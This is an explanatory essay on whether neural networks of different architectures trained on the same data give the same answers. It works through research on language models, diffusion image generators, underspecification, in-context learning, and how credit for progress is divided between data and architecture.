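A sharper test would be to train a transformer and a purely recurrent model on the same text to the same loss, then compare their losses on questions about passages of increasing length. If this account is right, the losses should be equal for passages of a few sentences, and the gap between them should grow steadily with passage length.

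## Do different architectures trained on the same data give the same answers?

Different architectures trained on the same data mostly give similar answers on ordinary inputs, although the closest comparisons involve small language models and small images. On unfamiliar inputs they can disagree a lot, but two runs of the same architecture can too, which makes it easy to mistake chance differences for effects of architecture.

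### Measuring agreement

A common way to compare two language models is to correlate their log-probabilities. Researchers record the logarithm of the probability each model gave to the word that actually came next, at many points in a text, and correlate the two lists. A correlation of 1 means that the values fall exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, but the probabilities can still differ. If one model's log-probabilities were always twice the other's, the correlation would be 1, but a word with a probability of 0.1 in one model would have a probability of 0.01 in the other.

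For questions with right and wrong answers, one can count how often two models are both right or both wrong. Accurate models score highly on this count even if their mistakes have nothing to do with each other, so researchers subtract the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa does this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the errors were independent. For two models that are each right 80% of the time, $p_e = 0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. If they agree on 90 of 100 questions, kappa is $(0.90-0.68)/0.32\approx0.69$. If they never get the same question wrong, they agree only on the 60 questions they both get right, the lowest number possible, and kappa is −0.25. This form of kappa doesn't distinguish between wrong answers, so two models that choose different wrong options still count as agreeing.

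Neither measure separates the effect of architecture from chance. Every training run has a random seed, a number that fixes its random elements, usually the starting weights and the order of the training data. The right baseline is therefore the agreement between two runs of one architecture with different seeds. Suppose two transformers that differ only in their seeds give the same answer to 88% of questions, two state-space models also agree on 88%, and a transformer and a state-space model agree on 86%. The mixed pair disagrees on 14% of questions, but 12 of those 14 percentage points would be there without any change of architecture.

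### Ordinary text

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) ran the most direct test on language models in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They trained a transformer, a Mamba model and RWKV (a modern recurrent network), each with 130 to 169 million parameters, on about two billion tokens of web text. They trained each architecture with six different seeds. For a given seed, all three architectures were trained on the same passages in the same order.

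Michaelov and colleagues then recorded the log-probability of one word in each of about 78,000 sentences that didn't occur in the training text. From step 80 of 4,000 onward, these log-probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.93 between models, across both architectures and seeds. By step 80, the models had been trained on about 42 million tokens, or 2% of the total.

Simple statistics account for much of this agreement. Michaelov and colleagues predicted each model's log-probabilities from how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how close its meaning is to that of the context. Together, these explained up to 98% of the variance early in training, when the models' predictions depended mostly on word frequency. The share then fell sharply but stayed above half, even for the largest transformer they examined, which had 12 billion parameters.

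How impressive a correlation of 0.93 is depends on this share. Suppose the simple statistics contribute the same part to both models' log-probabilities and explain a fraction $s$ of the variance in each. If $\rho$ is the correlation between what remains in the two models, the overall correlation is

$$r=s+(1-s)\,\rho$$

A correlation of 0.93 requires $\rho$ to be only 0.3 when $s=0.9$, but 0.86 when $s=0.5$. In the first case, the models could disagree about most of what is specific to each context and still have a correlation of 0.93. The high correlation at step 80 therefore shows little more than that every architecture quickly learns which words are common. The correlation stays high later in training, when the simple statistics explain less, so it is then stronger evidence that the models agree about specific contexts.

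Even then, a correlation of 0.93 allows sizeable differences on single words. If log-probabilities vary from word to word with a standard deviation of 3 nats, a plausible figure, two models with this correlation typically differ by about 1.1 nats on a given word, so one gives it about three times the probability that the other does. The reported minimum also covers both pairs that differ in seed and pairs that differ in architecture, so we can't work out from it how much of the difference comes from architecture.

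The test sentences probably favor agreement between the models. Each context is a single sentence or less, and Michaelov and colleagues kept only sentences with no capitalized word after the first, which removes nearly all names. As the section on equal loss described, transformers and recurrent models differ on tasks like recalling a name from far back in a text. The result is good evidence that small models of all three architectures make similar predictions in short, ordinary sentences, but it doesn't show whether they would still agree over long documents or after a thousand times more training.

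Michaelov and colleagues also found that every model's predictions go through the same stages during training, first following the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of longer sequences. But this happened with both training sets they examined, so it isn't evidence that the choice of dataset determines behavior. They suggest that the main cause may be the task of predicting the next word.

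### Image generators given the same noise

Betker's own example was about pictures. Researchers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to images and having a network predict the clean images. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. If these steps involve no further randomness, the starting noise determines the picture a given model makes, so researchers can give two models the same noise and compare their pictures one by one.

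In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared a range of models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, including both U-Nets, which are mostly convolutional, and transformers. They counted how often two models' pictures passed a similarity threshold, measured by a network built to detect copied images. Even for the least similar pair of models, 70% of the pictures passed. The training procedure, the way of adding noise and the sampling method also made little difference.

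So Betker was largely right about ordinary generation, at least for small pictures. But the pass rate was only 70%, and pictures that passed could still differ in detail.

The training objective matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues found no such agreement among two older kinds of generator, GANs and VAEs. This result doesn't establish their inference that these models had failed to learn the true distribution of images. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) point out in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* that the starting noise has the same distribution after any rotation. Two GANs could therefore produce exactly the same collection of pictures but assign them to different noise. The diffusion objective rules this out because, for every noisy image, only one prediction has the lowest expected error. That prediction is the average of all the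 clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how likely each is.

If the only possible clean images are the $N$ training images $x_1,\dots,x_N$, this best prediction for a noisy image $y$ is

$$f(y)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i\propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert y-x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Take a dataset of two one-pixel images, with values 0 and 1, and a noisy pixel of 0.6. If $\sigma$ is 1, the best prediction is about 0.52, close to the average. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, it is 0.99995. As the noise disappears, the prediction becomes whichever training image is nearest. A model with the lowest possible loss on its training set could therefore only copy.

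Diffusion models do copy their training images when the dataset is small. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained pairs of U-Nets on sets of face photographs with no images in common. With up to 100 photographs each, the two networks reproduced their own training images, so they generated different faces from the same noise. With 100,000 photographs each, they generated almost the same face from the same noise, and that face did not resemble any image in either training set.

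This experiment is sometimes hard to place in the dispute because it changed the data and kept the architecture. It shows that the choice of individual photographs hardly matters once there are enough of them. The two networks might agree because their training photographs showed faces from the same population, because the networks had the same inductive bias, or both. Kadkhodaie and colleagues credit the inductive bias, since 100,000 examples are far too few to determine an arbitrary distribution over images.

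Wang and colleagues varied both. They trained a U-Net and a transformer on each of two separate sets of 30,000 small face photographs. Given the same noise, all four networks produced similar faces, closer to one another than to the nearest training photographs. Much of this agreement has a simple source. Wang and colleagues also calculated the output of the best linear denoiser, which depends only on the average training image and the covariances between pixels:

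$$D(y)=\mu+\Sigma\,(\Sigma+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}(y-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average image and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. The formula keeps a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$ of any pattern with variance $\lambda$ in the data. With $\sigma^2=1$, it keeps 90% of a pattern with variance 9, such as overall brightness, and 9% of a fine detail with variance 0.1. The formula's pictures looked much like those of all four networks. When Wang and colleagues split the photographs into two sets with different averages or variances, the networks trained on them agreed markedly less.

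With images, as with text, different architectures agree partly because they all pick up the same simple statistics, which are the easiest part of the data to learn. The networks also use information beyond means and covariances, and they agree less on that. Wang and colleagues' linear model produced almost identical pictures for the two sets of photographs, while the networks' pictures differed more.

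### Does locality come from the architecture or the data?

A generator that reached the lowest possible training loss on a finite dataset would produce only copies of its training data, so something must keep real generators from reaching it. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) argue in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that the architecture does this. In a convolutional network, each output pixel depends on a limited patch of the input, a property they call locality, and the network treats every position in nearly the same way.

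They give a simple example in which the architecture accounts for nearly all of the difference in output. The training set has just two images, one all black and one all white. A network that uses the whole image and reaches the lowest loss generates only those two. A network that uses only 3×3 patches, trained on the same data, can produce an enormous number of black-and-white mosaics in which each pixel has the majority color of its own patch.

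Kamb and Ganguli calculated the best possible denoiser under these two restrictions and used it to predict the individual pictures that trained networks produce. On four small datasets, the best version of their theory typically explained 94% to 96% of the variation in a picture. For a U-Net with attention layers, which let distant pixels affect each other directly, it explained about 77%, compared with 48% for the unrestricted formula. However, the predictions relied on patch sizes measured in trained networks at each noise level, and the theory doesn't account for why the networks use patches of those sizes.

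Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that the patches come from the data. They note that transformers have no built-in locality and that in most U-Nets, each output pixel can depend on the whole image. An example with two pixels shows how locality can still arise. Suppose each pixel has variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the noise also has variance 1. To estimate the first pixel, the best linear denoiser gives its noisy value a weight of 0.37 and its neighbor's a weight of 0.28. If the pixels were uncorrelated, the neighbor's weight would be zero. In most photographs, nearby pixels are strongly correlated and distant ones much less so, so the best denoiser estimates each pixel mainly from its surroundings, whatever the architecture.

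The same calculation explains why the patches shrink as the noise disappears, which Kamb and Ganguli had to find by measurement. With a noise variance of 0.01, the weight on the pixel itself becomes 0.95 and the weight on its neighbor 0.04, because the neighbor adds little information when the pixel is nearly clean.

Lukoianov and colleagues tested this by changing the data. Networks trained on varied photographs used local patches, while those trained on centered portraits also used distant pixels, for example by linking one eye to the other. By editing the training images too slightly for a person to see, the researchers could make a network use pixels in whatever pattern they chose. When they replaced Kamb and Ganguli's measured patches with patterns calculated from the data, the predictions improved.

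This is strong evidence that flexible networks learn locality from the data, but architecture still matters because a network can't learn to use pixels that it never sees. Kamb and Ganguli found that a ResNet, a convolutional network that could see only 17×17 pixels of a 32×32 image at each step, made less orderly faces than a U-Net trained on the same photographs. The U-Net could use the whole image to place each feature.

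Architecture also has some effect on what a network learns when its built-in biases don't suit the data. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained networks on artificial images for which they knew the best way to remove noise. The networks came close to that method but also kept some wave-like patterns that were useful for ordinary photographs and useless for those images. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization in Diffusion Transformers* reports that a transformer generalizes better when its attention covers only a limited window, so building in locality can help even an architecture that can learn it.

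In their revised abstract, Lukoianov and colleagues similarly accept that architecture affects picture quality, but argue that its main role is to capture patterns already in the data. The size of this effect on quality is still poorly measured. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) studies only U-Nets because comparing architectures in a controlled way is "delicate".

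### When the training data fit two rules

Image generators that agree on ordinary pictures can disagree when used for a different task. Zhang and colleagues used diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 to fill in missing parts of images. U-Nets still agreed with each other, as did transformers, but agreement between the two groups dropped noticeably. Different seeds alone can't explain the drop, since models within each group still agreed.

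Zhang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. One is that the partly filled images are unlike anything in the training data. The other is that the filling method uses the slope of the network's output as well as the output itself. Two functions can have almost the same values but very different slopes. For example, $x$ and $x+0.01\sin(100x)$ never differ by more than 0.01, but the slope of the first is always 1, while the slope of the second varies between 0 and 2. Ordinary training constrains the network's values much more than its slopes.

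In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on familiar held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They found such models by changing only the random seed. In one case, networks that detected eye disease about equally well in photographs from familiar cameras differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training.

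Simple English questions are an example of data that fit two rules. "The dog can bark" becomes "Can the dog bark?" A learner who sees only such sentences might conclude that the first auxiliary verb moves to the front, or that the main clause's auxiliary does. The rules differ on "The dog that can swim will bark". The rule about word order gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?", while the rule about sentence structure gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?"

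McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?*, trained several architectures on examples that fit both rules, then tested them on sentences where the rules differ. They did the same with a second task, in which a verb could agree either with the nearest noun or with its grammatical subject. Every architectural feature they varied affected which rule the networks followed, including features with no obvious connection to grammar. Even LSTMs and GRUs, two closely related recurrent designs, had different preferences. Only networks that process a sentence along its grammatical tree consistently preferred the structural rule on both tasks. (Those networks need the tree as an input, so they also had information that the others lacked.)

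All these architectures could look equally competent on familiar sentences, since either rule gives the right answer there. This counts against the equal-loss version of the claim under its third reading, which is that the models agree on unfamiliar inputs.

But changing only the random seed can produce differences just as large. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, a transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples. Their accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence pairs ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. But on pairs that tested whether they recognized, for example, that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy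 ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

In such cases it makes more sense to say that an architecture changes the odds of learning a rule. Suppose 70% of the runs of one architecture learn the structural rule and 30% of the runs of another do. The probability that two runs follow different rules is then $2\times0.7\times0.3=0.42$ if they share an architecture and $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$ if they don't. Architecture has a real effect here, but a disagreement between one run of each is weak evidence of it, because runs of the same architecture also disagree often. We can learn much from a single pair of runs only when nearly all the runs of one architecture learn one rule and nearly all the runs of the other learn the other.

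### Whether broader data removes the disagreement

Defenders of the data view can reasonably reply that researchers deliberately made the training examples in these experiments ambiguous. A large collection of web pages contains many questions like "Will the dog that can swim bark?", which resolve the ambiguity. Broad enough data would therefore make most unfamiliar inputs familiar.

For an ideal learner, a few examples can outweigh a strong preference. Suppose the learner starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of the word-order rule and assumes a 1% error rate in the text. Each sentence that fits the structural rule but not the word-order rule multiplies the odds for the structural rule by 99. After two such sentences, the odds are nearly 10 to 1 in its favor. Real networks learn less efficiently, and they may memorize a few such sentences as exceptions. But if an inductive bias matters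 only where the data don't distinguish between the rules, adding data should reduce its influence.

The results of Michaelov and colleagues are consistent with this. Their test sentences were new to the models and came from a different collection of web pages, yet all three architectures gave similar probabilities. A new sentence can still be a familiar kind of input if it is made of ordinary parts.

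Wang and colleagues' theory makes the reply more precise, and also limits it. For linear denoisers, they calculated how much the prediction varies between models trained on different samples of $n$ images. The variance along any direction is approximately

$$\frac{\kappa^2}{n-d_2}\times(\text{a factor for the direction})\times(\text{a factor for the input})$$

where $\kappa$ is the noise variance, adjusted upward for the limited sample, and $d_2$ roughly counts the patterns that stand out from the noise. Once $n$ is large, the disagreement therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$. But the factor for the input grows with the square of its distance from the average image. An input three times as far from the average, in the same direction, has nine times the variance, and it takes about nine times as much data to bring the disagreement down to the same level.

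More data thus improves agreement on all inputs, but agreement is always lower on unusual ones. Wang and colleagues found the same broad pattern in U-Nets and transformers. Their formula describes disagreement between networks trained on different samples of data, not between architectures, so it supports the reply only indirectly. It also assumes that all images come from one distribution, and it may not apply to inputs from outside that distribution.

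Results on long texts give weaker support to the claim that different architectures trained on the same data give the same answers. Olmo Hybrid was trained on trillions of tokens of varied text, yet removing its explicit encoding of token positions changed its results on long texts, while hardly affecting those on short ones. Users can always supply a text longer than most of those in the training data.

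Architectures can also disagree on familiar inputs. Merrill and colleagues trained a purely recurrent model specifically to look up bits in a list, and it still often failed. Broader data can determine which of two rules is right, as it would for the question about the dog, but it helps much less when a model's architecture makes the right rule hard to learn or carry out.

### The same answers from different representations

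Two networks can give the same answers but have different internal representations, the lists of numbers that a network's layers compute from each input and use to produce the answer. The equal-loss version of the claim concerns only the answers, so different representations don't refute it unless they lead to different answers on some inputs.

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, compared the representations of small convolutional networks that recognize handwritten digits. The two networks in each of 20 pairs started from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same sequence. In 16 of the 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy, and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each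 other.

Mutlu compared their representations with centered kernel alignment, which measures how closely two networks agree on which images are similar. The score is 1 if the representations match apart from a rotation and a change of scale. In the 16 matched pairs, the score averaged 0.861 over two layers. Further training didn't remove the difference. In five pairs trained on all ten digits for 50,000 steps, the score was 0.810.

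The networks' behavior had converged less than the title suggests, because Mutlu matched them on accuracy. After 10,000 steps on all ten digits, the average error rates were 1.40% and 1.52%, and the two networks in a pair gave different answers for 2.74% of the images. If these figures come from the same images, both networks were wrong on at most 0.17% of them. Kappa would then be about 0.1 or lower, and each network would have correctly classified nearly all the images the other got wrong.

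All these networks had the same architecture, so the study is useful mainly as a baseline. If training order alone can produce lasting differences in representation, then different representations in a transformer and a Mamba model don't show that architecture caused the difference. Researchers would first have to know how much two transformers trained on the same data differ from each other.

A small change in architecture did seem to affect how long the differences lasted. Mutlu replaced the network's activation function, which sets negative values to zero, with one that keeps a small fraction of each negative value. After 50,000 steps, the two networks in a pair gave different answers to 1.44% of the images with the new function, compared with 2.56% with the original. This comparison used only five pairs, and the change in representations was not statistically significant by the usual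 tests.

Different representations had their clearest practical effect when Mutlu trained new classifiers on them. With 500 labeled examples of each digit, the average gap in accuracy between classifiers trained on the two networks in a pair was 0.09 percentage points. With 50 examples of each digit, the average gap was 0.58 points. Networks that are almost equally accurate can therefore differ in how well they support further learning from a few examples, much as Liu and colleagues found for language models with the same loss.

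## Can behavior be divided into a share due to data and a share due to architecture?

In the most direct test so far, better data did more than better models to improve small language models between 2019 and 2025. But the size of each share depends on which datasets and models researchers compare. Some abilities can't be meaningfully divided into shares, because they need both the right data and the right architecture.

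"Data determine behavior" can mean that data explain most of the differences within some group of models, or that changing the architecture would leave behavior the same. The first can be true when the second is false. If every model in a group has the same architecture, size and training method, then data and chance explain all the differences between them, but comparing them doesn't show what another architecture would do.

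### Data and models from 2019 to 2025

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one open model recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The oldest text collection, OpenWebText, had about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, Ultra-FineWeb, drew on scrapes of the whole web and used a trained classifier to select text likely to improve a model.

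Patel and Han compared models using OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. They didn't use loss because it would have unfairly favored models on text that resembles their own training data. With a budget of $10^{19}$ operations, they found that six years of better data had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while better models had cut it by a factor of 3.7. The equivalent annual factors are about 1.51 for data and 1.24 for models.

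They also trained each of the 49 combinations of seven recipes and seven text collections once, at about a third of that budget. They then fitted an additive model, in which the recipe and the text each contribute some number of points to the score. It explained 88% of the variance, but that is the share for recipe and text together, not for text alone.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, had proposed much the same experiment in 2025 and expected most of the gain to come from the datasets. Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in compute and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything else. Millidge argued that much of this algorithmic progress is really improvement in data. According to an opinion piece in Epoch AI's newsletter, this is the best argument for the importance of data. The piece cites companies' move from uncurated web pages to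 heavily processed, often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. Patel and Han's result matches Millidge's prediction, at least for small models and easy benchmarks.

The result is less informative about architecture. Patel and Han's "model" improvements include the optimizer, the starting weights and the learning-rate schedule, so architecture accounts for only part of the factor of 3.7. But every recipe uses a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the largest architectural difference that anyone has measured carefully, the gap between LSTMs and transformers. Gundlach and colleagues found that this gap widened as compute budgets grew. If Patel and Han had started from an LSTM, the gain from better models might have matched or exceeded the gain from better data.

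It is also unclear how the two gains change with scale. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same pages many times. But the gain from data could also grow with scale. At the common ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, $10^{19}$ operations are enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on six billion tokens. Even OpenWebText is large enough for that, so the experiment mostly measures the quality of the text. At $10^{21}$ operations, the model would need about 58 billion tokens, or more than six passes through OpenWebText, and the newer collections would also have the advantage of size.

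Another reason better models may matter more at scale is that they make larger budgets usable. Patel and Han think this was the models' main contribution, since large training runs can become unstable or run out of memory. A change that prevents a run from failing at $10^{25}$ operations might make no measurable difference at $10^{19}$. Millidge takes a similar view in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) and rejects the idea that architecture research is mostly a search for small changes that lower the loss. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) applies the same reasoning to optimizers and infrastructure, and dates the ability to scale from the arrival of Adam.

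The twelvefold figure also depends on the choice of benchmarks, just as the ranking of C4 and The Pile did. If newer text is closer to the tasks in the tests, some of the gain reflects that closeness, and other tests would give a different figure. Tuning may also affect it, because each recipe's developers chose its settings for their own models and data, and those settings may suit small runs better in some years than in others.

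### Turning gains into shares

Patel and Han describe the gain from data (12.0x) as 3.24 times the gain from models (3.7x). But independent compute gains multiply, so comparing their logarithms makes more sense. On that scale, data contributed 1.9 times as much as models, or 66% of the total.

Even this assumes that the gains multiply, and they don't seem to. Their product is about 44, while Patel and Han's estimate for both kinds of improvement together is 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 over six years. Noisy scores might explain part of the gap. If it is real, and if 12.0 and 3.7 are both gains over the 2019 starting point, then the share due to data depends on which improvement we count first:

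| Order | Gain from data | Gain from models | Data's share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | 12.0 | 1.25 | 92% |
| Models first | 4.05 | 3.7 | 52% |

Both rows describe the same starting point and final model. A Shapley decomposition averages the shares over all possible orders, which here gives data 72% of the credit. That is a reasonable way to divide credit, but someone who wants to know how much a particular model would improve with better data needs the gain for that model, not the average.

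The shares also depend on the categories researchers choose. According to MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), researchers applied a Shapley decomposition to 809 language models from 2022 to 2025. They divided the variation in performance among compute, algorithmic progress shared across the field, and advantages specific to each company. A better dataset that everyone used would presumably count as shared algorithmic progress, and a private one as a company's advantage. A large share for either category therefore wouldn't show how much data contributed.

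### Why the comparison set matters

Shares depend on the comparison even when there is no noise and the effects add up perfectly. Suppose three architectures get these scores on a benchmark:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 50 | 60 |
| Architecture B | 48 | 58 |
| Architecture C | 30 | 40 |

If we compare only architectures A and B, the choice of dataset moves a score 5 points above or below the average, which gives a variance of $5^2=25$. The choice of architecture moves it 1 point either way, for a variance of 1. Data therefore account for $25/26$, or 96%, of the variance. If we compare A with C instead, the variance due to architecture is $10^2=100$, and data account for only $25/125$, or 20%, even though switching between the same two datasets still changes the score by 10 points.

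The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974) made the general argument in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences, and he was criticizing its use to judge whether changing the environment could alter the trait. A trait can have a heritability of 1 in some population and still change completely in a new environment. Otherwise, he points out, inborn disorders of metabolism would be incurable.

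Lewontin compares two ways of building a wall. If two people each lay bricks, we can count how many each laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick. Statisticians avoid the problem by dividing up the variation between cases instead of the outcome of any one case, but the result depends on which genes and environments are common in the population.

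He allows one exception, when the effects of genes and environment simply add together, so that the gap between two genotypes is the same in every environment. The benchmark example has this property, since switching from dataset 1 to dataset 2 adds 10 points for all three architectures. The 96% still applies only to the comparison between A and B.

In *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006), Northcott goes further and argues that variance shares are a poor measure of causal strength even for a whole population. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples don't clearly separate effects from the measurable factors behind them. Patel and Han's experiment has the same problem. Even if the 2025 text accounts for a certain number of points, we don't know how much of that comes from the classifier, the range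 of websites or the share of educational pages.

Studying the models that companies have released can't give us a general answer either. *DataDecide* (2025) notes that such models differ in their data, optimizer and design all at once. A company with better data may also have better engineers, and a statistical analysis could then attribute the effect of the engineers' work to the data. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) uses a regression over 92 open models and finds that adding other design choices to model size and the number of training tokens improves predictions of performance by a relative 3% to 28%. Both the proportion of code in the training data and the method of encoding token positions seemed to matter. The size of the improvement depends on which designs people chose to release, and a design that every model uses can't explain any of the variation, however important it is.

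### An ability that needs both

Language models can often learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) found that it needed both a certain kind of data and a transformer.

They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence had eight pictures of characters, each followed by a numerical label, and then a ninth picture for the model to label. A character had the same label throughout training, so a model could memorize the labels. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times with its label, so the model could find the label in the sequence instead.

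To test for in-context learning, Chan and colleagues showed the trained models two new characters, four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. Each model then had to label another picture of one of them. Memorized labels were useless, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

Transformers learned to do this only when many of the training sequences were bursty and there were so many characters that each was rare. Ordinary text is similar in both respects, since a rare name tends to occur several times in one document and then not again for a long time. When a few characters were very common and many were rare, in roughly the proportions of words in natural languages, a transformer could memorize the common characters and also learn new ones from context.

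Chan and colleagues then trained LSTMs and simple recurrent networks on data that had worked for transformers, keeping the number of layers and parameters the same. They searched widely for good settings, but none of these networks did better than chance on new characters. The transformers were also better at memorizing labels, so the recurrent networks hadn't simply relied on memory instead.

As with the questions about the dog, the training data fit two rules. A model can label a bursty sequence correctly from memory or from context, and the data alone don't determine which it learns to do. Here, though, the same architecture could learn either rule, depending on how bursty the data were.

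To see what happens when we try to divide the credit, suppose that transformers trained on suitable data get 90% of the new characters right, and that all other combinations score 50%:

| | Unsuitable data | Suitable data |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 50% | 50% |
| Transformer | 50% | 90% |

The ability needs both suitable data and a suitable architecture, but dividing the variance into shares doesn't show this. The usual calculation attributes a third of the variance to data, a third to architecture and a third to the interaction between them. If we compare only transformers, data account for all of the variance, and if we use only suitable data, architecture does.

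An additive model can also fit such a case surprisingly well. Suppose that researchers test seven architectures on seven datasets, as in a grid like Patel and Han's, and that one architecture and one dataset are unsuitable. The 36 combinations without either of them score 90%, and the other 13 score 50%. An additive model then explains 92% of the variance, although the ability always depends on having both a suitable architecture and suitable data. The 88% that Patel and Han found therefore doesn't show that data and architecture act independently. Because they trained each combination only once, they also can't tell how much of the remaining 12% is interaction and how much is chance. (The 88% is still well above what chance would produce. With a separate effect for every recipe and every text collection, an additive model would explain 25% of the variance on average even if the scores were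 random.)

Lewontin similarly warns that researchers who find little interaction in a narrow range of conditions often assume that effects are additive everywhere, but interactions may be large outside that range. The full table of 49 scores is more useful than any percentage calculated from it, because it shows how each recipe's score changes with the data.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) cites later studies of how the diversity of training tasks affects in-context learning and why the ability can be temporary. Chan and colleagues had already seen some transformers use the context early in training and then come to rely on memory. So the same data and architecture can produce different behavior at different stages of training.

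Their result for recurrent networks probably doesn't extend to all recurrent designs, because they tested small networks of two older kinds, on pictures. Falcon Mamba can answer many questions about a given passage, so the architecture may need a good enough memory rather than attention itself.

### What counts as data

So far, data has meant a fixed collection of text or pictures. But several parts of training don't clearly belong to either the data or the architecture, and how we classify them can change the answer.

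The tokenizer is one of these. Patel and Han used the same tokenizer throughout, so their figures don't include any gain from better ones. Changing the tokenizer turns the same text into a different sequence of tokens, which also changes the loss per token. If one tokenizer divides a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 nats, and another divides it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 2.5 nats, both models give the whole passage the same probability, even though the second has a higher loss per token.

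This affects comparisons between real models. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of held-out data from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o, but that change came too early to explain the acceleration. The cause can't be inferred from the loss alone, because more or better code in the training data could lower this particular loss without any change to the model.

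The training objective is also hard to classify. Next-token training turns the sentence "The cat sat" into the examples "The" → "cat" and "The cat" → "sat", while training on masked words might turn it into "The ___ sat" → "cat". If "data" means the text, the data are the same in both cases and the objective is a separate influence, but if it means the examples the model learns from, changing the objective changes the data. The claim that data determine behavior is more plausible under this broader meaning, but partly because it now covers a choice about how to train.

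Synthetic text can reflect the architecture of the model that generated it, so architecture can influence a new model through its data. In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one. The Epoch AI newsletter cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the compute BERT needed. Someone had to train BERT first, and its outputs reflect whatever its architecture helped it learn. In a comparison like Patel and Han's, which didn't examine synthetic data, DistilBERT's savings would look like a gain of about 33 times from better data.

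This weakens one argument for the importance of data. *The data black hole at the center of AI* points out that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. It infers that data drive progress, since competitors can obtain data by distilling a public model but can't copy its architecture or training tricks that way. However, the original model's answers benefit from its architecture as well as its data. Fast imitation shows that much of what a model has learned can be passed on through its outputs, which would be possible whether data or architecture had produced the original model's abilities.

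Reinforcement learning goes further, because the model produces its own training data. In a simple version, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Let $q_\theta(x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to an attempt $x$, and let the reward $r(x)$ be 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. Ordinary training and reinforcement learning then move the weights in these directions:

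$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(x)\big]}_{\text{ordinary training}}\qquad\qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_\theta}\big[r(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(x)\big]}_{\text{reinforcement learning}}$$

Ordinary training uses a fixed dataset $D$, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own examples and learns only from the successful ones. Two architectures that start with slightly different abilities will therefore learn from different examples, even if they are trained on the same problems.

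Suppose two models learn from their own correct solutions, and one solves a hard problem in 1 of every 100 attempts while the other solves it in 1 of every 100,000. With 1,000 attempts each, the first model will have about ten correct solutions to learn from, while the second has about a 1% chance of finding any. If architecture caused the difference in success rates, it also determined which model gets useful data.

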